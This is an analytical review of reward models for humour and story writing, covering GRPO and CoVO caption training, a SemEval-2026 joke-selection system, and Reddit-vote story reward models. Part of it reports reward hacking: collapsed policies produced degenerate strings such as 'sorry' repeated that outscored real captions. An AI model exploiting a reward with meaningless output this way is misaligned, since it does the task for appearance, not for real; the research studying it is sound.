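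The first part is the same for every caption, so the score depends only on how rare the caption is in general, not on its connection to the cartoon. Franceschelli and Musolesi acknowledge that equal weights amount to maximising this rarity. The per-token averages and the separate prompt for guessing the cartoon make this equivalence inexact, so in practice the score can still reflect some connection to the cartoon. Lange gave the two terms equal weight in his caption experiments.

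CoVO had made outputs more varied. On NoveltyBench, a test that asks for ten answers to each prompt, it raised a 3-billion-parameter Llama model's count of distinct answers from 4.3 to 8.7 without lowering the benchmark's quality score. But Franceschelli and Musolesi had not compared CoVO with human judgements, and they warned that a policy could exploit it by writing something unpredictable and meaningless.

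### What the reward model learned

On pairs from 47 cartoons kept out of training, the reward model agreed with the voters 64.65% of the time. This is close to the 67% that Zhang and colleagues reported for GPT-4 Turbo, although the two tests used different pairs. The reward model had more difficulty ranking all of a cartoon's captions. Its rank correlation with the voters was 0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, equivalent to putting about 56% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. GRPO depends on this kind of ranking because it compares captions that the same policy wrote for the same cartoon.

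Lange read the ten pairs on which the reward model and the voters disagreed most. In one pair, the cartoon shows hunters camped on a mammoth's back. Voters preferred "Pachydermatologists", which treats the hunters as a skin complaint, but the reward model scored it −0.86. It gave +0.93 to "I prefer it to the spray", a line that could go with many cartoons. Those scores imply a 14% chance that voters would prefer "Pachydermatologists", according to the Bradley-Terry formula.

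In five of the ten pairs, the reward model scored a generic line above one that depended on a detail of the drawing. It also gave low scores to dialect spelling, deliberate typos and unusual length. These were the worst errors Lange could find, so they don't show how common such mistakes are.

A larger test showed that a feature unrelated to the joke affected the score. Some contestants had left a name or tag in their caption, marked with an @ sign. Lange removed the sign and whatever followed it from 642 captions and scored them again. The score rose for 70.5% of them, and the average change across all 642 was an increase of 0.38, or about 0.7 standard deviations. Voters may have disliked these tags too, in which case the reward model had learned a real preference, but that preference would still be a poor guide for a policy that never writes tags.

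### What training changed

Each version of the policy wrote 100 captions for each of the 47 test cartoons. Lange scored them alongside 30 human captions per cartoon.

| Source of captions | Humour score | Surprise | CoVO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human contestants | 0.806 | 3.26 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuned baseline | 0.847 | 1.70 | −0.67 |
| GRPO, humour score only | 0.847 | 1.72 | −0.65 |
| GRPO, CoVO only | 0.848 | 1.75 | −0.61 |
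| GRPO, both rewards | 0.848 | 1.75 | −0.62 |
| GRPO, surprise only | 0.847 | 1.76 | −0.61 |
| GRPO, relevance only | 0.847 | 1.70 | −0.66 |
| DPO, both rewards | 0.848 | 1.74 | −0.63 |

The humour score varies by about 0.2 from caption to caption, so a difference of 0.001 is negligible. A separate paired comparison found some statistically significant differences between versions, but they were tiny, and its averages do not match those in the table. The baseline and the policy trained on CoVO produced identical captions about 68% of the time.

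The table leaves out relevance, the half of CoVO meant to represent resolution, because it was −2.37 for every source, including the human contestants. Only surprise separated human captions from the policy's, and training on CoVO closed just 4% of the gap in surprise between the baseline and the human captions. Raising the baseline's temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, improved its CoVO score nearly seven times as much as training did.

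The gap alone does not show that CoVO measures humour, since a model usually assigns lower probability to people's writing than to its own. A better test would be whether CoVO predicts the votes among human captions. Lange had hundreds of thousands of rated captions but does not report this test.

### What people preferred

Lange had 46 people rank three captions for each of 20 test cartoons, giving 920 rankings. One caption came from the fine-tuned baseline, one from the policy trained with GRPO on both rewards, and one from the top 10% of human entries. People put the human caption first 66.4% of the time, the baseline's 18.9% and the GRPO policy's 14.7%.

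In direct comparisons, the human caption beat the baseline's in 74.9% of rankings and the GRPO policy's in 78.9%. The baseline beat the GRPO policy in 51.8%, a margin that chance could easily explain. The 920 rankings are strong evidence against a large improvement, but they cover only 20 captions from each source, so a few unusually funny or unfunny captions could hide a small improvement or a small loss.

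The reward model had scored the policies' captions slightly above human ones, which seems to contradict the study's results. Part of the difference may be because the people in the study saw only highly rated human captions. They were also a different audience from the magazine's voters, and 85% of them were under 30. When Lange asked whether every cartoon had at least one caption they found funny, 26 of the 42 who answered said no.

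### Was the optimiser at fault?

Lange first checked that GRPO could learn anything in his setup. He replaced the real reward with a dummy one that gave 1 to captions above a minimum length and 0 to the rest. The dummy reward rose by 26% in 500 steps, while the humour reward stayed flat. The gradients and advantages also looked normal, so a basic programming error is unlikely.

He then varied the settings that might have kept the policy from changing. Without the KL penalty, the network's weights still moved less than 0.2% from the baseline. Increasing the group size from 8 captions to 32, which should give a cleaner signal, raised the movement only from 0.173% to 0.178%.

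At 100 times the usual learning rate, which controls the size of each update, the policy trained on the humour score alone raised that score from 0.846 to 1.093, but it wrote the same caption for all 44 validation cartoons. Collapsed policies like this one produced strings such as "sorry" repeated 44 times, "myth myth myth" and blank space. Policies trained with CoVO collapsed at a learning rate ten times lower than the policy trained without it, although Lange had hoped CoVO would keep them stable.

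This is the best evidence against the rewards, because the optimiser succeeded in raising the reward and the result was worthless. Lange tried to repair the reward model by adding empty and repetitive captions to its training data with a humour score of zero. The string of "sorry" still outscored real captions, and accuracy on human captions, by that test's measure, fell from 81% to 62%. He abandoned the repair before training a policy on it.

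The results from the other algorithms are weaker evidence. PPO raised the humour score by 1.9% before the score fell again, but Lange ran it at the same low learning rate that had kept GRPO near the baseline. DPO improved the combined score, almost entirely by raising the CoVO part of it, and the gain disappeared with further rounds. Neither result shows what a moderate amount of optimisation would have done.

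The policy Lange tested on people had barely been optimised. In the check against the dummy reward, the KL divergence under the humour reward reached only 0.053. If that figure is per token, as is common in training software, a caption of a dozen tokens would total about 0.64, the same as choosing the best of four samples. OpenAI's policy for cheerful text had a KL target of 10. The learning rates Lange tried were far apart, and one policy hardly moved while others collapsed. He does not report combining a higher rate with a stronger KL penalty, which might have kept the policy from producing nonsense long enough to see whether the captions improved.

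Best-of-n would have tested the rewards without these complications. Lange could have drawn 50 captions per cartoon from the baseline, picked the one with the highest reward and another at random, and asked people which was funnier. If they had no preference, the reward would be failing to identify funnier captions, however well the optimiser worked.

### Incongruity without resolution

Lange concludes that the reward model responds to incongruity but not to whether anything resolves it. His clearest examples come from a second task, in which the policy replaces one word of a news headline. *President Vows to Cut &lt;Taxes&gt; Hair* (Hossain, Krumm and Gamon, 2019) introduced Humicroedit, a dataset of 15,095 such edits, each scored from 0 to 3 by five raters.

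An editor changed "Florida" to "tree" in a headline about Puerto Rican migration shaping Florida politics. Raters gave the result 0.4, but Lange's headline reward model predicted 2.94. "Tree politics" is odd, but it doesn't suggest a joke. In another headline, about Donald Trump pressing a red button so that a butler would bring him a Coke, an editor changed "Coke" to "comb". Raters gave that 2.6, presumably because they connected it with jokes about Trump's hair, but the reward model predicted only 0.23.

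These examples fit the conclusion, but they come from the reward model's 25 largest errors. An edit that the model badly overrates is by definition one that people found unfunny, and such edits will often be incongruous without making a joke. A model that scored edits at random would make the same kind of errors. This one was not much better than random on new headlines, where its accuracy was 56.8%, compared with 97.3% on its training data.

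A controlled test would change how a caption resolves the surprise while keeping the surprise itself. "I had the tailor over for tennis" is about as unexpected as the original shark caption, but it no longer explains the mannequin. If people consistently preferred the original in many such pairs and the reward model scored both versions alike, that would be direct evidence for Lange's claim. For now, the claim is a plausible reading of a small number of errors. The argument against CoVO is stronger, since its formula does not measure resolution and its relevance term was the same for every source of captions.

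### A shrinking vocabulary

On headlines, CoVO did change what the policy wrote. The baseline used 22.6 different replacement words per 100 edits, compared with 20.8 after training on CoVO and 20.5 after training on both rewards. "Hair" appeared 82 times in the baseline's edits and 126 times after training on CoVO. The average humour score stayed about the same.

A reward for surprise can produce more repetition because CoVO scores each headline separately, as OpenAI's reward model did with its smiling characters, so "hair" can be improbable in one headline after another. Every version of the policy changed "terrorist attack" to "terrorist toupee" in a headline about German police, and the reward model gave the result a high score.

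Hossain and colleagues noticed a similar habit in their human editors, who had begun to reuse a small set of words. They also noticed that raters were no longer surprised and found fewer of the edits funny, so they brought in new editors and raters as the project went on.

The results for headlines are less reliable than those for captions. Lange had only about 4,000 pairs for the reward model, even after adding headlines from FunLines, a humour-writing competition that *SemEval-2020 Task 7* (2020) used as extra training data. The original raters also agreed only weakly, scoring 0.20 on a scale from 0 (no consensus) to 1 (full agreement). When Lange trained the policy with GRPO, a program chose at random which noun or verb to replace, whereas human editors could choose the word whose replacement would be funniest.

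### Other explanations for the failure

Several limits of the project, rather than a general problem with rewarding humour, could explain the result. One student did the work, using small models and a reward model that was often wrong. Zhou and colleagues showed that a much larger model can learn to predict caption votes far more accurately. Lange cautions that his results apply only to his own system and that he may have chosen poor settings.

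He also argues that the fine-tuned baseline left little room for improvement. That was true only by the reward model's scores, which were already higher for the baseline's captions than for human ones; the people in the study clearly saw room for improvement.

Another possible cause is that the policy worked from text descriptions of the drawings, which may omit the detail that makes a joke possible. But the policy often made poor use of the descriptions it had. Lange classified 1,400 captions for two cartoons, one of a caveman painting a mammoth and one of a knight at a tailor's. About 24% ignored the scene, and a similar share made real use of it. The rest mentioned something in the scene without building a joke on it, as in "I think I'll pass on the helmet."

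To test the effect of images, he trained a 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 that took the cartoon itself as input. For CoVO's relevance term, he used CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches a picture. His derivation shows that an ideal matching model would rank captions in the same order as the original term.

The captions mentioned more of what was in the drawings but seemed more descriptive than funny. CLIP may have encouraged this, because it learned from pictures paired with text that often describes them. The policy also repeated itself more, and the share of distinct captions per cartoon fell from 76% to 32%.

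The reward fell from 18.6 to 15.7 during this run, so the optimiser failed to raise even the score it was training on. The run also did not use the humour reward model, so it is not evidence against that model, although Lange takes it as further evidence that the reward was the bottleneck. Adding images was not enough in this setup, which had a smaller policy and a different reward, but images might still help a well-trained policy.

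SaLT Lab, a group at Carnegie Mellon University, reports a better result from a similar combination. According to the model card for *HumorGen GRPO Think 7B*, the lab used GRPO to train this 7-billion-parameter model on Bradley-Terry humour scores, with written reasoning before each joke. The lab calls it the strongest model in its own comparison. Although the developers are judging their own model, their claim is a reason not to conclude from Lange's failure that GRPO or Bradley-Terry rewards generally fail.

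## Choosing the funniest joke for an audience

Tikhonov and Ivanov entered SemEval-2026 Task 1, a contest in which programs wrote jokes and people voted between them. Existing language models, with no further training, wrote 50 candidate jokes for each prompt, and a small preference model trained on human comparisons chose which one to submit. Lange never tried using his reward to select captions this way. The preference model was good at predicting votes like those it was trained on, but much less accurate with other audiences. The system came first in English and Chinese, tied with the organisers' simple baseline.

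### The contest and the candidates

*MWAHAHA* (2025) gives the rules of the humour task at SemEval, an annual series of competitions in language processing. The name stands for "Models Write Automatic Humor And Humans Annotate". In the main subtask, each joke had to either relate to a news headline or include two words that rarely occur together. Teams received these prompts in English, Spanish or Chinese, but no labelled jokes to learn from. In a separate subtask, teams had to produce captions for short animated images.

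The organisers chose these constraints to stop programs from repeating jokes they had memorised. In 2023, Jentzsch and Kersting reported that over 90% of 1,008 jokes collected from ChatGPT were repeats of the same 25. Choosing the best of 50 candidates helps little if most of them are the same few jokes.

Tikhonov and Ivanov therefore tried to generate varied candidates. They used Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5, and prompted the models to list associations with the headline or words, then expand and refine the list before combining some of them into jokes. They also used a sampling technique that drew on less probable outputs. A program removed jokes that were too long or lacked a required word, then grouped near-duplicates and kept the most typical one from each group.

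### Learning what raters favour

The selection step is best-of-n, which had also helped with *New Yorker* captions, but its score came from an unusual kind of preference model. Tikhonov and Ivanov built it as follows:

1. A language model read each pair of jokes in the training data and wrote 7 to 10 short descriptions of how they differed.
2. A clustering algorithm grouped several thousand of these descriptions by meaning, and the team dropped the small groups.
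3. A language model merged overlapping groups, leaving 17 features, such as a clear punchline, subverted expectations, economy of words and dark humour.
4. For any pair of jokes, a language model then judged which had more of each feature, on a scale from 0 (entirely the second joke) to 1 (entirely the first).
5. A regression learned from the raters' choices how much weight each feature should have.

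The first stage of the regression set the weights of unhelpful features to zero, and the second fitted the remaining weights while keeping them small. The weights show what an audience seems to like, which is hard to see inside a large reward model. The features came from differences between real jokes, though developers can also write such criteria by hand.

One of the team's examples compares two jokes about pi. In the first, someone claims to know all the digits but forget their order. In the second, a friend has an irrational fear of pi. The language model gave the first joke 0 for wordplay, 1 for natural dialogue, 0.95 for subverting expectations and 0.05 for economy of words. Subtracting 0.5 from each gives −0.5, 0.5, 0.45 and −0.45, so that positive numbers favour the first joke.

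Suppose an audience's weights for those features are 1, 0.5, 2 and 1. The total is then 0.2, which the σ function used in the Bradley-Terry model converts to a 55% chance that a rater prefers the first joke. An audience that loves puns might have a weight of 3 for wordplay, which would lower the total to −0.8 and the chance to 31%. These weights are invented, but the calculation shows how one set of features can represent different tastes.

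Comparing every pair of the 50 candidates would take 1,225 comparisons per prompt. The team reduced the number by starting with random pairs, then favouring pairs of dissimilar jokes and pairs that linked otherwise unconnected groups. A Bradley-Terry or Elo calculation then turned the predicted winners into a ranking.

### How accurate the predictions were

Tikhonov and Ivanov tested the method on three sets of comparisons. The first came from votes on jokes posted to Reddit. The second came from raters hired through Scale AI, who judged a mixture of human-written and machine-written jokes. The third came from Humor Arena, the team's own website, where visitors made 2,543 comparisons between machine-written one-liners. The table shows how often each method predicted the human choice on pairs kept out of its training data.

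| Data | Comparing two jokes on the features | Scoring each joke separately | Asking a model which joke is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 63% | 41% |
| Scale AI raters | 64% | 58% | 32% |
| Humor Arena | 77% | 45% | 37% |

The first two methods use the same 17 features, so the language model's judgements seem more useful when it sees both jokes together. The team's examples suggest this is because many decent jokes would get the same scores when judged alone. When a model scored a pun about the price of air for tyres on its own, 12 of the 17 scores were exactly 0 or 1. When the model compared the pi jokes, it called only one feature a tie.

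The 77% for Humor Arena probably overstates how well the method would choose among similar candidates, because Tikhonov and Ivanov left out visitors' answers that both jokes were good or both were bad. In each remaining pair, at least one visitor preferred one joke to the other.

The last column is strange, because choosing at random would give 50%. Tikhonov and Ivanov offer no explanation. Bad luck is very unlikely to be the cause, since even with 1,000 comparisons, chance would usually move the result by less than 2 percentage points. A tendency to pick the first joke would not explain it either, if the jokes were in random order.

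Choosing the joke the model rejected would have been right 59%, 68% and 63% of the time, and the 68% would have beaten the feature method on the Scale AI data. But other tests make it unlikely that the model's preferences really were the opposite of the raters'. GPT-4 Turbo picked the better *New Yorker* caption 67% of the time. *Cross-Model Humor Preference Modeling with Cards Against Humanity* (Winter and Lakhany, 2026) cites an experiment by Fettach and colleagues in which leading models predicted human choices in that party game better than chance, though only modestly.

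An error in scoring the baseline seems more likely. If the model refused to choose in 40% of cases and was right in 60% of the others, counting refusals as mistakes would give an accuracy of 36%. Reversed labels could also produce the pattern. The 45% for scoring Humor Arena jokes separately also needs explaining, because a regression that learned nothing should be right about half the time. Unless someone finds the cause, the feature method's lead of 32 to 42 points over the model judge does not reliably measure how much the features helped.

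### Moving to another audience

Tikhonov and Ivanov also trained the feature method on each set of comparisons and tested it on the other two.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Scale AI | Tested on Humor Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit votes | 83% | 52% | 51% |
| Scale AI raters | 72% | 64% | 66% |
| Humor Arena | 61% | 61% | 77% |

The model trained on Reddit was the most accurate on its own audience, at 83%, but barely better than chance on the other two. A developer who saw only that figure would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on other audiences. Clear punchlines and subverted expectations mattered to all three audiences, while other features seemed to matter only to particular communities.

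Different tastes cannot fully explain the table, however. The model trained on Scale AI raters predicted Reddit votes better than it predicted the choices of other Scale AI raters, which should not happen if Reddit users simply had a different sense of humour. The Reddit pairs may have been easier because the jokes in each pair differed more in quality.

The Reddit model may also have learned to rely on a feature that hardly varied in the other collections. For example, if it relied mostly on natural dialogue, it would have little basis for comparing one-liners without any. Reddit votes also depend on when people post and how many others see the joke. Showing the same jokes to several audiences would separate differences in taste from these other causes.

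Tikhonov and Ivanov had hoped to adjust their model for the contest using votes from the trial phase, but the competition's schedule and procedures did not allow it, so they used the Humor Arena preferences instead. That model was right 61% of the time on the two other audiences in the table.

Even 61% accuracy on random pairs could be useful for choosing among 50 jokes. If the jokes' true funniness and the model's scores are both normally distributed, that accuracy implies a correlation of about 0.34. The highest-scoring joke would then be, on average, 0.76 standard deviations funnier than the average candidate, which puts it around the 78th percentile. At 77% accuracy, the correlation is about 0.75 and the chosen joke is around the 95th percentile. The real benefit could be smaller, because jokes written for the same headline by the same few models may be harder to tell apart than those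 in the test pairs.

### Sharing first place

The entry's ratings were 1041 in English (95% confidence interval 1009 to 1064), 1081 in Chinese (1031 to 1127) and 1091 in Spanish (1053 to 1121). It ranked first in English and Chinese, and second in Spanish.

According to MWAHAHA's *Results*, anyone on the internet could vote, and the organisers also paid raters recruited through Prolific. Chiruzzo (2026) told the teams in *Submission List, Annotation, and Paper Submission* that entrants could not vote in the final phase. The organisers then calculated ratings with a Bradley-Terry model.

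Several systems could share first place. The organisers explained in *Results of the Eval Trial phase* (2025) that a system's rank depended on how many others were significantly better, so every system without a significantly better rival was first. After the final vote, an entrant asked in *Clarification Regarding Competition Ranking* (2026) where her team had placed, and the organiser Santiago Castro replied that it was first "along with 8 other systems (including the baseline)".

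That baseline, Gemini 2.5 Flash with simple prompts, tied for first place in every subtask of a competition that attracted 37 teams (Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues, 2026, *SemEval-2026 Task 1*). Most of the elaborate systems were rated only slightly higher, with overlapping confidence intervals.

Systems that tied may not have been equally funny. The confidence interval for Tikhonov and Ivanov's English entry is 55 points wide, and on the usual Elo scale a 55-point lead means winning 58% of comparisons. The contest could have failed to detect a modest advantage, but it provides no good evidence of one.

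It also cannot separate the effect of good selection from that of good writing. *HumorGen* (2026) compared 15 models on 50 of the contest's headlines, using Llama 3.3 70B as the judge. GPT-5, one of the three models that wrote Tikhonov and Ivanov's candidates, came first with a rating of 1379, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got 1248. No people judged those jokes, but the result suggests that a model that writes well could get a good rating without a preference model.

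Tikhonov and Ivanov did not compare the joke that the preference model chose with a random joke from the same 50. If voters preferred the chosen joke, the difference could only come from selection. Tikhonov and Ivanov have released their candidates and rankings, so someone else could run this test.

A fine-tuned model may have done better than either system in the trial phase. The user insa_abbas led the English subtask with 1282, compared with 1096 for the baseline and 1081 for Tikhonov and Ivanov. This was apparently Insa Abbas, whose paper *SLPGJFWUInsa at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (Abbas and Abdul Rauf, 2026) describes fine-tuning a model on machine-generated and human-curated data. The username is not in Chiruzzo's list of final entrants, so the lead cannot be checked directly against the final vote.

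### When an average hides disagreement

Tikhonov and Ivanov argue that a human label for humour is best understood as a sample from a range of preferences. Only one joke can win a contest, and which one wins can depend on the method used to combine conflicting judgements.

Suppose 55% of raters give joke A a 3 and the rest give it a 0, while everyone gives joke B a 1.7. The average for A is 1.65, so a reward model trained on average ratings will score B higher. But if the same people choose between the two jokes, A wins 55% of the votes.

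Comparisons can also favour B once other jokes are included. Joke C is weak, and everyone gives it 1. People who love A prefer it to C, and people who hate A prefer C. The table shows the share of votes that each joke in the left column wins.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joke A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| Joke B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| Joke C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

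If raters compare every pair equally often, a Bradley-Terry model ranks B first, even though most people prefer A to B. Adding a bad joke changes which of the two good ones scores higher. A contest with many weak entries therefore favours jokes that almost everybody finds acceptable. But if a preference model predicts only the majority's choice for each pair, A wins both its comparisons and comes first. Tikhonov and Ivanov's system seems to have combined predictions of this kind, whereas the contest counted individual votes.

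A distributional reward model shows the disagreement by predicting how likely people are to give each rating. For joke A, an ideal model would predict a 55% chance of a 3 and a 45% chance of a 0. Training can use the same kind of loss as the Bradley-Terry model, applied to each rater's rating.

Developers can then choose a joke based on what they want from the distribution. B is the better choice if they want the highest average, or if they want to avoid zeros, perhaps because the joke will open a speech to strangers. A is better if they want the most people to give at least a 2. If a model produces only a single score, the way it combines the ratings determines this choice.

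Disagreement about humour is difficult to predict. In *SemEval 2021 Task 7*, Meaney, Wilson and colleagues (2021) collected 10,000 texts and had 20 people aged 18 to 70 rate each one. They asked entrants to predict whether a text was humorous and whether its humour ratings varied by more than a set amount. The entrants' systems did well at the first task but less well at the second. This may be partly because the labels for the second task are noisy. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, a variance estimated from 20 of them has a standard error of about a third of the variance.

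### Predicting one person's taste

An application that can show different jokes to different people can use both A and B. Showing A to the people who love it and B to everyone else would produce an average rating of 2.4, compared with 1.7 for showing everyone B. Even a model that correctly identified only 60% of the people in each group would raise the average to 1.8.

A personalised reward model tries to do this by taking both the joke and the rater into account. One simple design would extend the feature method. If x is the list of feature differences between two jokes, w the weights that all raters share and uᵢ the adjustments for rater i, then

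P(rater i picks joke A) = σ((w + uᵢ) · x)

Training would penalise large adjustments, so the model would mostly follow the shared taste for someone with only a few votes and depart from it further as that person's votes accumulated. Humor Arena's 2,543 comparisons came from 391 sessions, about 6.5 per session, which is far too few to learn 17 separate weights for each visitor.

Grouping similar people would require less data from each person. In *Crossing the Line*, Meaney (2020) proposed collecting raters' demographic information and grouping ratings by it, instead of averaging them all. Grouping helps only if people within a group agree with each other more than people in general do. Two people of the same age and nationality can still disagree about puns, so grouping people by their past choices may work better.

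Winter and Lakhany tested how much past choices help in predicting a judge's taste, although their judge was another language model. They used the family edition of *Cards Against Humanity*, in which players complete a sentence with the card they think a judge will find funniest. GPT-4o was the judge and Claude Opus 4.5 the player. They repeated and reordered the choices until they had 244 hands on which the two models consistently preferred different cards. They drew examples from 97 of these hands and used the other 147 as the test.

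| What Claude received | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| A request to choose the funnier card | 0.7% |
| A request to choose what the judge would prefer | 19.0% |
| The same request, with GPT-4o named as the judge | 25.9% |
| Examples of GPT-4o's choices | 72.8% |
| The examples and GPT-4o's reasons for them | 82.3% |

The starting point is low because the test included only hands on which Claude's favourite was wrong. The improvement from examples is still large. Naming the judge helped much less, which fits the finding that GPT-4o hardly changed its choices of *New Yorker* captions when researchers assigned it different roles.

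But Claude may not have learned much about GPT-4o's taste. The two models also disagreed on every hand in the example pool, so Claude could have scored almost perfectly on this test just by choosing the card it found less funny. That rule would have failed on ordinary hands, where the two models often agree. Winter and Lakhany could check for this by including hands on which both models prefer the same card.

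Predicting one person's ratings would also be harder, because they vary with the person's mood and the jokes they have just read. If someone gives joke A a 3 on Monday and a 0 on Tuesday, a model of that person's settled taste cannot predict both ratings. Developers could ask the same raters about some jokes twice, a few weeks apart. A personalised model could learn only from the disagreements between raters that appear both times.

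## Reader votes as labels for story quality

Tikhonov and Ivanov's joke model predicted Reddit votes well but was close to chance on other audiences. Fein and colleagues found a similar limit when they used Reddit votes to judge whole stories. Their best reward model agreed with readers on 78% of pairs of human-written stories. When it ranked stories written by GPT models, raters agreed with it only 56% of the time.

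The votes come from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where one user posts an idea for a story, others reply with complete stories, and readers upvote the replies they like. The forum has about 19 million subscribers and over a million stories. Developers get the votes for free, and two replies to the same prompt make a natural pair for comparison. But, as with Reddit jokes, the vote totals also depend on when a story was posted and how many people saw it.

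### Turning votes into pairs

Chen, Vo and colleagues (2022), in *StoryER*, had already tried the simplest approach on the same forum, pairing stories that had at least 50 upvotes with stories that had a total of zero or less. This gave 116,971 pairs, and a reward model trained on them picked the higher-voted story 73.9% of the time. Because the gap in votes was wide, small chance differences probably decided the order of few pairs, but a story with a total of zero may have had only a handful of readers.

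Fein and colleagues used stricter filters. Both stories in a pair needed at least 10 upvotes, because one or two extra readers can reverse the order of stories with fewer. The winner's lead also had to be at least 25% of its own total, so a story with 10 upvotes could lose only to one with 14 or more. If each vote is an independent event, a lead of 14 to 10 is still only 0.8 standard deviations, with roughly a one in five chance that a larger group of readers would reverse it. A lead of 140 to 100 is 2.6 standard deviations, which is below the three that Zhang and colleagues required for their caption pairs.

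The third filter removes pairs in which the story with more votes was posted first. If a story from nine in the morning has 200 votes and one from noon has 80, the first may be better, or it may lead only because it had three more hours to collect votes. Fein and colleagues kept pairs in which the later story had more votes, because it had collected them in less time.

In the pairs that remained, the longer story won 65% of the time, so a program could do well by counting words. The timing filter may have contributed, since a story that appears later has often taken longer to write. To remove the pattern, the team sorted the pairs into 100 groups by difference in length, then discarded pairs until the longer story won as often as the shorter one at each difference. This must have removed at least 30% of the pairs. It probably also removed some real information, because a longer story has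 more room to develop its characters, but a reward model that favours length would be easy to exploit.

After these steps, Fein and colleagues had 43,827 training pairs from before 2023 and 2,480 test pairs from later stories. No filter corrected for a writer's reputation, which they acknowledge can also attract votes.

To test whether filtering justified the loss of data, they trained reward models with 1 billion parameters on larger, less strictly filtered datasets. With 395,000 pairs and no timing filter, accuracy levelled off at 65%. With 1.03 million pairs that passed the timing filter but had no length balancing, it levelled off at 70%, and the model usually preferred the longer story. Training on the 43,827 filtered pairs worked better than either. If the earlier story tends to win because it is earlier, a model trained on another million such pairs will learn the same mistake. Some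 of the advantage may be due to the test, though, since its pairs had passed the same filters.

### Predicting the votes

The table shows how often each judge chose the story that readers had preferred.

| Judge | Agreement with readers |
|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry reward model, trained on the votes | 78% |
| Generative reward model, trained to answer "A" or "B" | 78% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extra training | 73% |
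| Generative reward model, trained to give reasons first | 72% |
| DeepSeek-R1, no extra training | 71% |
| GPT-4.1, no extra training | 70% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no extra training | 58% |

With 2,480 pairs, chance typically moves these figures by about 1 percentage point, so it is unlikely to explain the trained models' lead over Claude. The best Bradley-Terry model started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama, far smaller than the leading commercial models. Fein and colleagues tried several prompts for the untrained judges, including some that asked which story would get more upvotes on Reddit, and kept the most accurate one for each family of models. These judges date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may have narrowed the gap.

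### Why written reasons might hurt

The 72% is surprising because reasoning before answering usually helps language models with mathematics and code. Fein and colleagues suggest that this reasoning adds noise when models judge which story is better.

Their training method offers a more specific explanation. The reward model learned to imitate reasons written by GPT-4.1, which agreed with readers only 70% of the time, so it may also have learned GPT-4.1's preferences. Imitation also gives the votes less weight in training. If an explanation is 100 tokens long, the verdict is only one of the 101 tokens that the model learns to predict, whereas the version that answers "A" or "B" is trained only on the verdict.

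Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge suggests a third possibility. If readers can't fully explain why they like a story, a model that has to explain its reasons before judging may give too much weight to whatever is easy to describe. Fein and colleagues compared the judges' explanations with their accuracy and found that verdicts were right more often when the explanation discussed the plot. Most other features of the explanations made little difference.

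Later experiments suggest that imitation is at least part of the problem. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models that critique both stories before choosing between them. Two models were fine-tuned to imitate human critiques, mostly of ordinary chatbot answers. Their accuracy on the LitBench test then fell, from 62.8% to 60.5% for one and from 67.0% to 63.8% for the other.

They then used reinforcement learning instead. A correct verdict earned a reward, with a bonus if the critique made the right points. A separate model, trained on 12,000 human critiques, listed those points and checked for them. A model can pick the better of two stories half the time by luck, so rewarding the verdict alone also reinforces bad reasons. With this training, the two models reached 65.7% and 69.6%. Without the bonus, the second of them reached 67.2%. Critiques can therefore improve, but the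 case for them is still modest, because DPO took that same model to 69.3% and every result was well below 78%, although LitBench stories were only part of the training data.

Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Creativity*, criticise LitBench's reward models for not explaining their choices. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to compare over 4,000 pairs of stories that professional screenwriters had judged, showing it each pair in both orders. They kept its reasons only if it agreed with the screenwriter both times, which left about 1,400 pairs, or roughly a third. Random guessing would have left a quarter. After further training with reinforcement learning, their model agreed with screenwriters 68% of the time. This is not comparable with LitBench's 78%, because screenwriters' choices may be harder to predict than the combined votes of many readers.

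### What readers vote for

Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs themselves. The winners often had an unexpected twist or a surprising joke. In one, a tyrant queen wins over her opponents with absurd politeness instead of war. In another, written for a prompt requesting a twist ending in 50 words or fewer, a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the microphone, pours out the shampoo and washes her hair. The losing stories were often dry, confusing or crowded with characters, but bad grammar rarely set them apart.

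The team also used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks data down into a few recurring features. The autoencoder described the differences between the two stories in each pair using 32 features, with about four active at a time. A language model named the features from examples, and a weighted sum of them predicted which story had won. Stories did better if they showed a character's thoughts and feelings in detail, commented on their own storytelling, or had witty and darkly humorous dialogue. They did worse if they explained their invented world at length, swung suddenly from despair to hope, or described pain and illness vividly.

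The weighted sum was right 61.2% of the time, 11 points better than chance. The full reward models were 28 points better than chance, so most of what they learned is missing from the list. Some of the names are also hard to reconcile, since the strongest sign of a losing story was first-person narration focused on the narrator and the strongest sign of a winning one was emotional self-reflection by the main character.

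Fein and colleagues conclude that the votes reflect writing quality and not just popularity. The features show that readers responded to something in the writing, but the analysis used only the text, so it could not measure the effect of a writer's reputation or the time of day. As with the replies to "Make me cry in two sentences", a vote also doesn't show which quality the reader liked. A policy trained on these votes might therefore learn to add a twist to a story that needed a quiet ending.

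The preferences also come from a particular community. In an earlier version of the paper, the team cited reports that Reddit's users are disproportionately male and educated. Chen and colleagues had found a sign of local taste in their own model, which scored text from 0 to 1. Popular stories from the forum averaged 0.69 and unpopular ones 0.35, while children's books averaged 0.32, passages from BookCorpus 0.29 and fairy tales 0.23. Few readers would rank fairy tales below the forum's least popular stories, and the researchers blamed the model's error on the difference in writing style.

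### From human-written to model-written stories

A reward model used for training has to score a language model's stories, but LitBench contains only stories that people posted. Fein and colleagues therefore took 40 of its prompts and had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each. They scored these with their best Bradley-Terry model and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring stories for each prompt. Between 10 and 13 raters, from a pool of 46 in the United States and Britain, compared each pair. The raters chose the higher-scoring story 56.4% of the time.

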